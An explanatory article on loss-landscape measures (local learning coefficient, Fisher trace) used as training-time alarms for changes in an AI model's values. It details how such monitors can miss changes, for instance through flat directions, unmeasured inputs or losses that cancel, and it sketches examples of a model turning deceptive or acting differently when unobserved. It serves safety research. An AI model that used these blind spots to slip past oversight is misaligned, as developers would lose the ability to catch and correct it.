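# Changes in an AI model's values that loss-landscape measures can miss

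## What a loss-landscape alarm measures and what counts as a missed change

A loss-landscape alarm is a check that developers can run while they train an AI model. At intervals, they take a saved copy of the model, compute a number that describes how its error responds to small changes in its internal settings, and investigate if that number has moved too far. The aim is to catch unwanted changes in what the model pursues, refuses or conceals while developers can still stop the training. The idea grew out of developmental interpretability, a research programme that studies how structure forms inside neural networks as they train, and most of the evidence for it comes from small models. The alarm can also fail to go off when the model's values change, and identifying when this happens requires knowing exactly what the number measures.

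### Weights, loss and the landscape

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. The loss measures how badly the network does on a set of inputs. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over many positions in many texts. If a model always gives the right token a probability of 0.5, its loss is about 0.69, and raising that probability to 0.9 lowers the loss to about 0.11. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss on a batch of examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training.

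The loss landscape is the loss as a function of the model's weights, with the inputs held fixed. If a model had only two weights, one could draw the landscape as a map of hills and valleys. Nobody can draw it for billions of weights, but "direction" and "valley" still have the same meaning.

Changing the fixed inputs changes the loss landscape around the same model, as Jesse Hoogland, who directs the research organisation Timaeus, said in Filan's interview *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*. A landscape statistic therefore describes the model only on the data chosen for the measurement.

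### Flat directions and the Fisher information

A flat direction, also called a degenerate direction, is a direction in weight space along which the loss on the measurement data does not rise. Large networks have many of them because many different settings of the weights compute the same function.

The Fisher information describes something close to flatness, but in terms of the model's predictions. Write p(y|x, w) for the probability that a model with weights w gives to output y on input x. In the form given by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, the Fisher information is the matrix

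F = the average of ∇log p(y|x, w) ∇log p(y|x, w)ᵀ,

where ∇ collects the rates of change with respect to each weight, and the average runs over the inputs x and over outputs y drawn from the model's own predictions. For a direction v, the quantity vᵀFv is the average squared rate at which the log-probabilities change as the weights move along v.

For example, a model might have just three weights, used as scores that softmax turns into the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Raising only the first score gives vᵀFv = 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. Raising all three equally gives zero, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. Zero Fisher information along a direction means that no prediction on the chosen inputs changes to first order, though predictions on other inputs may still change.

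Classical statistics mostly deals with models in which the Fisher information is positive in every direction and no two settings of the weights give the same predictions. Neural networks violate both conditions. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) call such models singular and use tools from singular learning theory, the branch of statistics Sumio Watanabe founded to handle them.

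### The volume law

The statistic at the centre of this work is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Start at a local minimum of the loss, allow the loss to rise by a small amount ε′, and measure the volume V(ε′) of nearby weights that stay within the allowance. As ε′ shrinks towards zero, so does the volume, and it does so according to a power law:

V(ε′) ~ c · ε′^λ.

The exponent λ is the LLC. In some landscapes a logarithmic factor multiplies the right-hand side, but the two cases below don't have this factor. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) gives the same law without it. Lau and colleagues interpret λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the permitted loss increase is halved. A low LLC means that many nearby settings of the weights are nearly as good, so there are more flat directions, or flatter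 ones.

The first example is a bowl in d dimensions, where the loss exceeds its minimum by K = h₁w₁² + … + h_d·w_d², with every h positive. The weights with K ≤ ε′ fill an ellipsoid whose half-axes are √(ε′/h₁), √(ε′/h₂) and so on. Each axis contributes a factor of ε′^(1/2), so the volume scales as ε′^(d/2) and λ = d/2. The steepnesses h affect only the constant c, not the exponent, so the LLC stays the same even if the bowl becomes ten times steeper.

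A model with two weights, u and v, answers a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) with u·x₁ + v·x₂. If every measured input is (1, 1) and the right answer is always 0, the squared error is K = (u + v)². K stays the same when u rises as fast as v falls, so this is the flat direction. Within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, the weights with K ≤ ε′ form a strip along that direction, about 2 long and √(2ε′) wide. The length does not depend on ε′, so the area scales as ε′^(1/2) and λ = 1/2, although the model has two weights. Cutting ε′ by a factor of 100 shrinks the low-loss area a hundredfold for a two-dimensional bowl but only tenfold for this strip.

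A change of variables gives the same answer without drawing the strip. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any such change that is smooth and invertible. With s = u + v and t = u − v, the loss becomes s², which does not depend on t. Each unused direction lowers the LLC by 1/2. A direction can also be partly used, as when the loss rises as w⁴ instead of w² and the direction contributes 1/4 instead of 1/2. Measures built on curvature alone cannot distinguish that case from a completely flat direction, because the curvature of w⁴ at zero is zero.

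Nobody can compute the LLC of a real network exactly, so researchers estimate it by perturbing the weights around a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises on average.

### Why geometry might give warning

The loss itself is a poor way to detect changes in a model, because many different functions share the same loss and a falling average can hide abrupt changes in individual abilities. Barez and colleagues explain that a model may acquire many skills, each suddenly, while the total loss falls smoothly because the skills matter in different fractions of the data. They conclude that a loss curve without a bump is not evidence against a transition.

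Developmental interpretability starts from the conjecture that the shape of the loss landscape around a network's weights holds more information than the loss itself. If the network reorganises internally, the number and kind of flat directions should change, even if the loss barely does. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) describes a programme that aims to detect structural changes when they happen in training, trace them to a subset of the weights, and place them among the structures already there. Ideally, developers would then prevent misaligned values from forming or abort the run. The post *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* links detecting such changes directly to values, on the view that most of the risk lies in sudden, undesired changes to values or capabilities during training.

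The main empirical support for this hope comes from *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They trained two small transformers (the architecture behind current language models): a language model with about 3 million weights and a regression model with about 50,000 weights that learns to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. They estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training, used plateaus in the resulting curve to divide each run into five stages, and looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure. The language model first learned which token tends to follow which, then common short phrases, then built the induction circuit, a two-part mechanism that continues patterns seen earlier in a text. These developments lined up with the LLC stages. In the regression model, two stages of falling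 LLC coincided with worsening performance on inputs of unusual size, while performance on typical inputs kept improving. This is encouraging for an alarm because it links changes in the LLC to a change in behaviour on outliers.

In the final stage of each run, the LLC changed, but the researchers found no significant change in the model. They do not claim to have found every development, and they expect only "macroscopic" ones, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to stand out in the curve. They did not establish that changes in geometry cause changes in structure, or the reverse. They also did not track any values. Learning to continue a pattern alters a large share of a language model's predictions, but a new disposition to conceal something might alter very few.

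*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a change in goals. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to train an agent to reach a piece of cheese in a grid. The cheese lay in the top-left corner in some episodes and could lie anywhere in the others. They used regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, in place of the loss. In the runs used for LLC estimates, the agent typically went through three phases. It first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and took the cheese only if it lay on a suitable path, and finally went straight for the cheese wherever it was. The average LLC estimate over 25 runs rose from 28 to 126 to 329 across these phases, so the change from corner-seeking to cheese-seeking registered strongly in the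 geometry. But the training data contained many episodes in which the two goals call for different moves, and the new goal earned more reward. An unwanted change of values in a deployed model could happen without either of these conditions.

In 2023, Hoogland and colleagues, who founded the programme, included the main danger in their list of ways the agenda could fail. Only a few important structures might form in sudden transitions, while almost everything else arrives gradually, with no discrete marker. In a comment under their post, John Wentworth argued that gradual change is the easier problem for safety, because outsiders can watch where behaviour is heading and extrapolate. That holds if somebody is watching the relevant behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe the primary goal of developmental interpretability as scientific explanation rather than prediction or intervention. An alarm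 requires more than explanation, because someone has to decide during the run whether to stop and look.

### An alarm as four choices

Whoever builds a loss-geometry alarm has to choose:

- a statistic S, such as the LLC, a summary of the Fisher information, or some other measure of local volume or curvature;
- the measurement data D on which to compute it;
- a reference r, the value that would count as normal, taken for example from an earlier checkpoint or from a run known to be sound;
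- a threshold τ, the departure from normal that triggers an investigation.

At checkpoint w, the alarm fires if |S_D(w) − r| > τ. The phrase "the alarm did not fire" has a definite meaning only if S, D, r and τ are all specified.

Hoogland and colleagues fixed a statistic and measurement data in the transformer study, but they did not need an alarm's reference or threshold because they smoothed the LLC curve and located its plateaus after the run was over. An alarm has to work from the part of the curve measured so far. In the cheese experiment, the LLC estimates within the final phase had a standard deviation of 85 around a mean of 329, so a reference taken from a sister run would be imprecise. The estimate also drifted downwards late in training in every run, although the policy barely changed. An alarm with a threshold wide enough to ignore such movements will also miss real changes that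 move the estimate by the same amount.

### Value-relevant and missed changes

A value-relevant change is a change in what a model tends to pursue, refuse or conceal, judged by its behaviour on a set of inputs, which must be specified. For the agent in the grid, "seeks the cheese" and "seeks the corner" describe the same behaviour whenever the cheese is in the corner. They describe different behaviour only on grids where the cheese is elsewhere, so a change from one to the other has to be judged on those grids.

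For language models, the named set is usually a list of prompts. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) studies models that become hostile or deceptive on unrelated questions after further training on a narrow task. Each checkpoint answers 72 open-ended questions, including one that offers to grant it a wish, and a second model grades the answers. A checkpoint counts as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers are misaligned, which means at least five if all 72 can be graded. This cut-off lies between a noise floor of about 1.4%, or one answer in 72, and the level of about 8% at which misalignment becomes clear in the model's behaviour.

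Such a change can happen after the model has learned most of its training task. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tracked models as they learned to write insecure code. In the seven runs that became misaligned, an average of 93% of the task learning came before the misalignment appeared. Someone tracking only progress on the task would have seen little further change from that point on.

A change can meet this definition even if nobody has tested for it. A model that answers all 72 questions well may have changed its answer to a question that nobody thought to ask, and that would also be a value-relevant change.

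Let B_Q(w) be the rate of the behaviour in question on the named set Q, and let δ be the smallest difference in that rate that would matter. A missed change, or false negative, between two checkpoints is one in which B_Q moves by δ or more while the statistic stays within τ of its reference at every checkpoint along the way. Whether a change is missed depends on Q and the alarm's four settings, so one alarm may miss a change that another detects. This definition can undercount the alarm's failures. If the statistic moves more than τ from its reference because the model learned a harmless skill in the same week, the change in values does not count as missed, even though investigators may well find the skill and stop looking.

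In the model with two weights, an alarm can miss a change completely. Suppose the weights move from (0, 0) to (5, −5). On the measured input (1, 1), the answer is still 0, and the loss, the Fisher information and the LLC are unchanged. On the input (1, 0), the answer goes from 0 to 5. If Q consists of that input, no threshold would have caught the change. Comparing models by any single invariant has this weakness. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* states that different LLCs show that two models differ, but equal LLCs don't show that they are the same.

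A loss-landscape alarm can miss a change in three ways. The weights can move along flat directions, so that behaviour changes on other inputs while the loss on the measurement data and its local shape stay the same. The measurement data can contain none of the inputs that reveal the new value, or too few to affect the average loss much. Or the change can build up so slowly that the measured difference between a checkpoint and its reference never exceeds the threshold, especially when the reference is itself a recent checkpoint.

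## Choosing the statistic, its settings and its reference

Whether an alarm misses a change depends partly on how its statistic is estimated. Two teams can estimate the LLC of the same checkpoint on the same data and get figures several times apart, even if neither made a mistake. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* attributes this to the sampler's settings, which affect the estimate but not the true coefficient. Whoever builds the alarm therefore needs to know how each setting affects the estimate.

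### From noisy steps to an estimate

The usual method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which mixes ordinary training steps with random noise. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, set out the procedure. The sampler starts at the checkpoint w\* and repeatedly moves the weights by

Δw = (η/2) · [−nβ ∇L(w) + γ(w\* − w)] + noise,

where L is the loss on a small batch of measurement data, η is the step size, and the noise is Gaussian with variance η for each weight. The term with ∇L pulls the weights downhill, and the term with γ, the localisation strength, pulls them back towards the checkpoint. The factor nβ is the number of measured examples times the inverse temperature. The larger it is, the more strongly the loss resists the noise. The estimate is then

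nβ × (average loss at the visited weights − loss at the checkpoint).

If random nudges to the weights raise the loss in many directions, the average loss rises a lot and the estimate is high. A larger nβ keeps the weights closer to low loss, which shrinks the raw rise. Multiplying by nβ compensates for this.

Lau and colleagues set β to 1/ln n, following Watanabe's theory. Chen and Murfet note that researchers now often use other values because the sampler behaves better. The original rule also makes the estimate depend on the size of the dataset. With 5,475 measured positions, nβ is 636, and with twice as many it is 1,177, so a team that enlarges its measurement data halfway through a run also changes the estimator's settings.

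### What the estimate counts

Suppose the checkpoint sits at a minimum and the loss nearby is quadratic. Along each direction the loss then rises by ½μu², where u is the distance moved and μ is the curvature. (The curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.) A sampler with small steps and enough time visits the displacement u with a probability proportional to

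exp(−nβ · ½μu² − ½γu²).

This is a bell curve with variance 1/(nβμ + γ), so the average rise in loss is ½μ/(nβμ + γ). Multiplying by nβ, dividing top and bottom by γ, and writing s for nβ/γ gives each direction's contribution. The whole estimate is the sum

½ Σ sμ/(1 + sμ).

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses the same formula. A direction with curvature μ contributes 0.495 when sμ = 100, close to the full ½, but 0.25 when sμ = 1 and only 0.005 when sμ = 0.01. Directions with curvature well below 1/s therefore add very little to the estimate, so the ratio s sets its resolution. Chen and Murfet call the inverse temperature a resolution dial and prove, under some assumptions, that the estimate hardly responds to sufficiently rare patterns in the data.

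The model with two weights and loss (u + v)² has curvature 4 along one diagonal and 0 along the other. Its true LLC is ½, and its estimated LLC is 0.4 at s = 1 and 0.499 at s = 100. Unlike the true LLC, the estimate can change when an already curved direction becomes more curved. At s = 1, increasing a direction's curvature from 1 to 10 raises its contribution to the estimate from 0.25 to 0.455. At s = 1,000, the same increase raises the contribution by less than 0.001.

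The count did not level off as s increased in Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights and 154 publicly released checkpoints. Ji and colleagues computed the distribution of curvatures for each part of the model and evaluated the formula at many values of s. Between s = 10⁴ and s = 10⁶, each tenfold increase in s roughly quadrupled the estimate, and beyond that it grew even faster. "The number of constrained directions" in such a model therefore means the number whose curvature is above a chosen threshold, and that threshold has to stay the same for the whole run.

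The units of the weights also matter, because they set the size of μ. Ji and colleagues measured displacements relative to the typical size of the weights in each matrix at the final checkpoint. For one component, a late attention head that helps to read off which bracket is needed, half the sum of curvatures was 0.048 at the start of training and 0.050 at the end. When they used the typical size at the current checkpoint instead, the same quantity rose from 0.001 to 0.050. An alarm on this component would therefore have registered a fifty-fold rise in the second set of units but almost no change in the first. The researchers preferred fixed units because a given displacement then means the same change in the weights throughout training. But the final checkpoint isn't available during training, so an alarm would have to take its units from an early one.

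### Count, trace and whole-model total

When every sμ is small, the formula reduces to ½s times the sum of the curvatures. That sum is the trace of the Hessian, or of the Fisher information if the loss compares the model with its own predictions. When s is large, the formula approaches a count of constrained directions. A published "LLC estimate" may therefore be either of these two quite different statistics.

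An invented model with 100 directions shows how far apart they can be:

| State of the model | Trace | Estimate at s = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 directions with curvature 10, 90 flat | 100 | 5.00 |
| The 10 steep directions become twice as steep | 200 | 5.00 |
| 10 flat directions acquire curvature 0.1 | 101 | 9.54 |
| 10 flat directions acquire curvature 0.0001 | 100.001 | 5.04 |

When existing constraints tighten, the trace doubles but the count hardly changes. New, gentle constraints raise the count but hardly change the trace, and if they lie below the resolution, neither statistic changes much. An alarm that uses only one of the two will therefore miss some changes at any threshold.

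A single number for the whole model dilutes local changes, although it is easy to plot. If a model had 144 equally important parts and one of them doubled its contribution, the total would rise by 0.7%, far less than the scatter between sister runs in the cheese experiment.

Measuring each part separately can also miss changes, because parts can back each other up. Ji and colleagues give the example of an output a + b − ab with both weights at 1. Changing either weight alone leaves the output at 1, so each weight looks completely unconstrained, but setting both to 0 makes the output 0. Only a joint measurement shows that the pair matters. They found that the eight attention heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B are similarly redundant. Changes in the sum of the heads' traces correlated with changes in the sum of their separate effects on the predictions (0.71), but not with changes in the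 effect of removing all eight together (0.03). If a disposition had such backups, separate measurements of the parts could show little change while the disposition came to depend on the group as a whole.

### What the loss compares the model with

The loss inside the statistic also needs a reference to compare the perturbed model's predictions with, separate from the alarm's reference value r. The three candidates are the labels (the tokens that came next in the data), the checkpoint's own predictions, and the predictions of a fixed earlier checkpoint.

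A model might refuse a certain harmful request with probability p = 0.9 at one checkpoint and p = 0.1 at a later one. For a weight that acts directly on the log-odds of refusing, the Fisher information is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at both checkpoints.

With labels, and with refusal as the recorded answer, the loss on this request rises from 0.11 to 2.30. A plot of that loss would show the change, although the curvature is still 0.09. But labels complicate the LLC estimate, because the checkpoint is often not at a minimum of the labelled loss. The sampler can then move to weights with lower loss than the checkpoint, which can make the estimate negative. Suppose the loss in one dimension is ½(u − b)², with its minimum at u = b and the checkpoint at u = 0, and set nβ = 100 and γ = 1. The estimate is 0.495 if b = 0, but −1.5 if b = 0.2. A shift in the estimate may therefore mean that the curvature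 changed, or only that the checkpoint moved closer to or further from the minimum, as it might after a change of learning rate.

The labelled loss also doesn't depend on how the model distributes probability among the answers other than the label. If the model moves probability from a harmless wrong answer to a harmful one, the loss stays the same.

Using the checkpoint's own predictions as the reference guarantees that the checkpoint is at a minimum of the loss. The loss is then the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the checkpoint's predictions to those of the perturbed model, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, taken over the checkpoint's own outputs. It is zero at the checkpoint and cannot be lower anywhere else, and its curvature there is exactly the Fisher information. Ji and colleagues chose it for their local measurements for this reason.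 The drawback is that each checkpoint is compared only with itself. The model that refuses 90% of the time and the model that refuses 10% of the time both have zero loss and identical curvature. If the reversal happens between two checkpoints, the alarm misses it, even though the request is in the measurement data, no flat direction is involved and the change was abrupt. The choice of reference creates this blind spot, which adds to the three described earlier.

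Comparing the model with a fixed earlier checkpoint would reveal the reversal. On this request, the KL divergence from the old predictions to the new ones is 1.76 before any weights are perturbed. Using this divergence as the loss in the LLC estimator would lose that information, because the estimator subtracts the loss at the current checkpoint, which is not at the minimum. It makes more sense to record the divergence separately, alongside the landscape statistic. However, the divergence also rises when the model learns harmless things. It is also not strictly a measure of geometry, which is a fair argument for not relying on geometry alone.

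The result also depends on which outputs are compared. Ji and colleagues normally compared predictions over the whole vocabulary. When they compared only the relative probabilities of the four closing brackets, the median estimate on natural text fell to 0.06% of its full-vocabulary value, so nearly all of the geometry measured there was unrelated to which bracket to close. A full-vocabulary statistic on prompts that invite refusal might likewise mostly reflect wording and style rather than whether the model refuses.

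### A test against a known mechanism

Ji and colleagues compared these statistics with a mechanism that they had identified independently. Pythia-1B reads strings of nested brackets of four types and has to supply the right closing bracket. A known solution is to keep a stack of the brackets still open, so the researchers knew the correct value of every intermediate quantity. At its final checkpoint, the model gives the right closing bracket at about 60% of the positions tested. Most of its errors are new opening brackets, which are usually legal.

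They analysed the circuit without using geometry. They divided the model into 144 components: 128 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and 16 MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process each position separately. To find the circuit, they set components' outputs to zero and then restored components until the model had recovered 80% of its preference for the right bracket over a wrong one. With further tests they assigned roles to 26 components in five stages, from encoding the bracket to shaping the final prediction. When they removed the part of the activity that carries the stack, accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random parts of the same dimension left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

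They then measured the geometry of all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints and compared it with each component's causal effect, meaning how much the predictions change when its output is set to zero. Changes in the Fisher trace between neighbouring checkpoints correlated with changes in causal effect. The median rank correlation was 0.51 after the researchers controlled for overall loss, weight size and training step, and the correlation was positive for 97% of the components. For absolute levels, the median was only 0.15.

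The 0.51 association between a component's trace and its own causal effect mostly reflects a trend that the components share. Ji and colleagues still got 0.50 when they paired each component's trace with the median causal effect across the whole model. The trace of every component fell during training, by a median factor of 9.4, and rose again late, so an alarm that compares the trace with an early checkpoint would go off during ordinary training. Subtracting the median component would remove the trend, but also any real change that affects the whole model at once.

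A change in a component's trace may come from other parts of the network. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models from pieces of different checkpoints to locate the source of the changes. They attributed 44% to the later parts of the network, 35% to the earlier parts, and 21% to the component's own weights. An investigator who looks for the cause in the component whose trace changed will therefore often be looking in the wrong place.

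The count, taken at s = 10⁶, was more specific. Its changes had a median correlation of 0.40 with the component's own causal effect and only 0.13 with the model-wide median. But the median correlation with causal effect was 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit and 0.09 for the 26 inside it. The explanation given is that a circuit component gains influence by growing stronger along directions that the data already constrain. The trace reflects this growth, but the count doesn't, because those directions already contribute their full ½ each.

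This may be the study's most worrying result for a values alarm. A model that has learned from its training text what deception looks like already has some of the machinery for deceiving. If a disposition to deceive develops by strengthening that machinery, as the bracket circuit developed, a count would hardly change. Nobody has shown that dispositions develop this way, but the bracket circuit gives no reason to assume they don't.

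Ji and colleagues found one local quantity that tracked causal effects, with a correlation of 0.97 between changes in the two. They scaled a component's output up or down slightly and measured how sharply the predictions responded. This is nearly a small-scale version of the removal experiment, so the agreement is not surprising. The measure is useful to someone who already knows which component and inputs to watch.

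At the final checkpoint, the researchers also tested whether the LLC estimate ranks the components in the same order as their causal effects. The rank correlation was 0.64 on synthetic brackets but 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where it was slightly negative among the attention heads alone. These results are for s = 10, where the estimate ranks components almost exactly as the trace does, so they are results about the trace. The drop is hard to interpret because the natural sample had only 177 scored positions, against 5,493 synthetic ones, and the researchers had not identified the circuit on natural text. With perturbations of the same absolute size for every weight, the correlations were 0.86 on synthetic brackets and 0.56 on natural text. Agreement on synthetic data evidently does not guarantee agreement on ordinary text, but the size of the drop depends on how the perturbations are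 scaled.

The study covers one model, one training run and one synthetic task. A second, independently generated batch of strings reproduced the trace result for a panel of 33 components, which makes a fluke of the inputs less likely but is not evidence about other models. Matching brackets is also a skill with a right answer at every position, and a change in what a model pursues may look quite different. The study is best read as a test of the measures under conditions that favoured them.

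### When the sampler leaves the neighbourhood

The formula in s assumes the sampler stays where the loss is roughly quadratic. Standard SGLD did not stay there in Pythia-1B. Ji and colleagues tried common settings on five components and on the full model, at four checkpoints. The median displacement at the end of the run was about three to seven times the typical size of a weight, depending on the settings, and no chain ended within the region where the model's predictions are preserved.

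Each step adds noise with variance η to every weight, so after 160 steps with η = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ a weight has moved by about √(160 × 2.5 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 0.063, more than twice the size of a typical weight in most of the matrices. The pull of the loss was far too weak to prevent this. In their large sweep of the model, it was about a hundred-thousandth of the noise at each step. A γ of around 700,000 is large enough to hold the weights in place, but the localising term then overwhelms the loss and the samples no longer depend on the model.

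With the settings of that sweep, the sampler's perturbations raised the full model's loss at its final checkpoint from 1.38 to 10.56, close to the roughly 10.8 that guessing uniformly over the vocabulary would give. If the perturbed loss is always near that level, the estimate is roughly a constant minus the model's ordinary loss. Over the 154 checkpoints, the whole-model estimate had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the loss. An alarm built on it would mostly have tracked the ordinary loss, which the landscape statistic was meant to improve on. The approximation fits much less well after step 2,000, so the estimate was not purely a copy of the loss, but it was no longer a local measure of anything.

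Across training, the estimates for single components from the far-flung samples followed the formation of one internal representation, the distance to the last unmatched bracket, with a correlation of 0.46 after the same adjustments. No local quantity followed it. But an alarm has to work with changes, and for changes between neighbouring checkpoints the correlation was 0.02.

Ji and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the permitted region in advance. A perturbation counted only if the predictions moved by a KL divergence of at most 0.02, loss and accuracy stayed within similar limits, and no weight matrix moved by more than half its typical size. They obtained the curvatures by multiplying the Fisher matrix with random vectors, which avoids writing the matrix out, and then evaluated the formula directly at any chosen s. Inside the region, everything beyond curvature changed the estimate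 by a median of 0.03% at s = 10⁴. At this scale, and this close to the checkpoint, the LLC's theoretical advantage over curvature-based measures made almost no difference, and a builder could compute the curvature count without running the sampler.

This does not overturn the stages that Hoogland and colleagues found in small transformers, where the sampler may well have stayed closer to its starting weights. But an LLC curve from a large model needs an accompanying plot of how far the samples moved and how the loss changed. A team that has to keep SGLD can also raise nβ and γ by the same factor. This leaves s unchanged and shrinks the region the sampler explores, although with noise this strong the increase would have to be enormous.

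A small test posted on a forum in 2026 offers similar evidence, but it deserves much less weight because it has not been peer reviewed and uses a toy network that squeezes a few features into two dimensions. The author trained 20 copies with identical settings and different random seeds. Only about a quarter went through the clean jump in structure that the LLC is supposed to mark. Where the jump occurred, the LLC was higher than at random points of the same run. But the LLC also drifted in a setting where no such jump takes place, and the drift was about three times as large as in the standard setting. The features had appeared early in training, long before the jump and the accompanying rise in the LLC. An alarm tuned on that signal would have gone off late in some runs and without a structural cause in others.

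## Which flat directions can carry a change of values

Careful settings make an estimate more accurate, but they can't make it reflect anything the measured loss leaves out. The weights can move a long way along a flat direction without raising the measured loss, and most of this movement is harmless. Whether a particular move is harmless depends on what happens to the model's outputs. They may stay the same on every input, change only on inputs outside the measurement data, or change on the measurement data in ways whose effects on the average loss cancel out.

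### Movement that changes no output

If someone swaps two neurons in the same layer, together with all their connections, the network still computes the same function. The swap is a jump from one point in weight space to another, but some continuous changes to the weights also preserve the function. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling its incoming weights therefore doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the doubling. Multiplying and dividing by any other positive factor also works, so the weights can move along a curve without changing the network's output for any input.

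The model's values therefore can't change along such a curve. Moving along it can affect how the model responds to later training, because the gradients differ at the new point, but any change in values would come from that later training.

In the 2024 podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (AXRP), Murfet, a mathematician, calls these scaling symmetries boring because they are obvious from the architecture. He cares more about flat directions that exist only at some settings of the weights, since they reflect how the network is solving its task. Each unused direction lowers the LLC by ½, so a change in the LLC can mean that the network has started or stopped using some of its weights.

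Murfet first describes a degeneracy as a way to vary the weights without changing what the network computes, and then as a way to vary them without changing the loss. The second description also includes weight changes that alter the network's behaviour but not the loss. This can happen when the behaviour changes only on inputs that the loss doesn't cover, or when the old and new behaviours happen to have the same average loss. An alarm based on loss-landscape measures can miss the change in either case.

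### Movement that only other inputs reveal

Take a model with two weights that answers an input (x₁, x₂) with

f = a·x₁ + b·x₂.

Consider a model that outputs ax₁ + bx₂, where the right answer is x₁, every measured input has x₂ = 0, and x₁² averages 1. If the loss is half the squared error, its average is K = ½(a − 1)², which does not depend on b. Changing b from +1 to −1 therefore leaves the shape of the landscape around the model's weights exactly the same, but it changes the model's answer on the input (0, 1) from +1 to −1. If x₂ marked situations in which the model believes that nobody is checking its work, this change would reverse what the model does in those situations.

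Every statistic computed from outputs on these inputs is the same before and after, including the trace, the LLC, the estimate at any resolution s, the loss on each example, and the divergence from an earlier checkpoint's predictions. Measuring more inputs with x₂ = 0 would not help. The overall size of the weights is also unchanged. Tracking the distance travelled in weight space would show that b had moved by 2, but weights move throughout training, and distance alone is not enough to distinguish harmless movement from harmful movement.

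For b to reach −1, the training data must normally contain inputs that the measurement data lack. The two datasets could easily differ in this way if a team measures its landscape on a sample of general text and fine-tunes the model on something else. If the training inputs all had x₂ = 0, the loss would not move b, because every example's gradient with respect to b would be zero. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, would move b towards 0 but not past it.

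A ReLU neuron that responds only to some unusual cue outputs 0 on everything else, so its outgoing weight behaves exactly like b. Smoother kinds of neuron have a small nonzero output on those other inputs, but the same problem arises. If the neuron's output on the measured inputs is about 0.001, the curvature along its outgoing weight is about 10⁻⁶, and at s = 10⁴ this direction adds 0.005 to the LLC estimate whether the weight is +1 or −1.

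### Movement that cancels in the average

A change can also escape when the revealing inputs are in the measurement data. Suppose half the measured inputs are harmful requests, for which the recorded answer is a refusal, and half are harmless requests, for which the recorded answer is help. Between two checkpoints, the model becomes more willing to comply with both:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
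| Probability of refusing a harmful request | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Loss on harmful requests | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Probability of helping with a harmless request | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Loss on harmless requests | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average loss | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fisher trace | 0.198 | 0.198 |

The Fisher trace calculation assumes one weight for each of the two types of request, acting directly on the log-odds of the recorded answer. The loss then depends on both weights in the same way, so swapping their values swaps the landscape's two axes without changing its shape. The LLC estimate is therefore the same at the new checkpoint as at the old one.

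Neither checkpoint is at a minimum of the average loss. The straight line between them passes through weights with an average loss of about 0.36, so a compromise between the two would perform better overall. A path that holds the average at 0.4 has to curve around this region of lower loss. Exact cancellation is therefore easiest to imagine in a model that is still learning, where improvement on one type of input can offset deterioration on another.

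The per-type losses show the change clearly, since one has tripled and the other has fallen by two thirds, but this depends on how the team sorts the requests. If it had sorted them by language, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests in each, it would have found a loss of 0.4 for every language at both checkpoints. It is safer to save the loss on every example. The changes in loss then average 0, but their absolute values average 0.4. The divergence from the earlier checkpoint's predictions also rises, to 0.177, because divergence is never negative and the two types therefore cannot cancel out.

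Geometric measures sometimes detect such trades. The LLC fell when the regression model of Hoogland and colleagues got better on typical inputs and worse on unusual ones. The trade in the refusal example goes undetected because its two types of input are mirror images of each other, and real types of input seldom match so closely.

### Level loss with changing geometry

An unchanged loss doesn't imply an unchanged landscape around the weights. In the next model one weight does two jobs:

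f = uv·x₁ + u·x₂.

The measured inputs again have x₂ = 0 and the right answer x₁, so K = ½(uv − 1)². The loss is zero wherever uv = 1, and the weights (u, v) can move along that curve from (1, 1) to (2, ½). This move doubles the answer on the unmeasured input (0, 1) from 1 to 2. The LLC stays at ½ along the curve, because only the direction across the curve raises the loss, so an alarm on the LLC could not catch this change. The trace of the Hessian is u² + v² on the curve and rises from 2 to 4.25, so an alarm on the trace could catch it.

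The loss K = u²v⁴ behaves differently. It is the squared error, without the usual factor of ½, of the model f = uv²·x₁ + u·x₂ when x₂ = 0 and the right answer is always 0. The loss is zero if u = 0 or v = 0, so the zero-loss set is two lines that cross at the origin. Near (0, 1), the loss is close to u² and the LLC is ½. Near (1, 0), the loss is close to v⁴ and the LLC is ¼. The weights can move from the first point to the second through the origin without any rise in the loss, but the LLC falls from ½ to ¼ and the trace falls from 2 to 0.

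| Model | Move | Answer on (0, 1) | Loss | LLC | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
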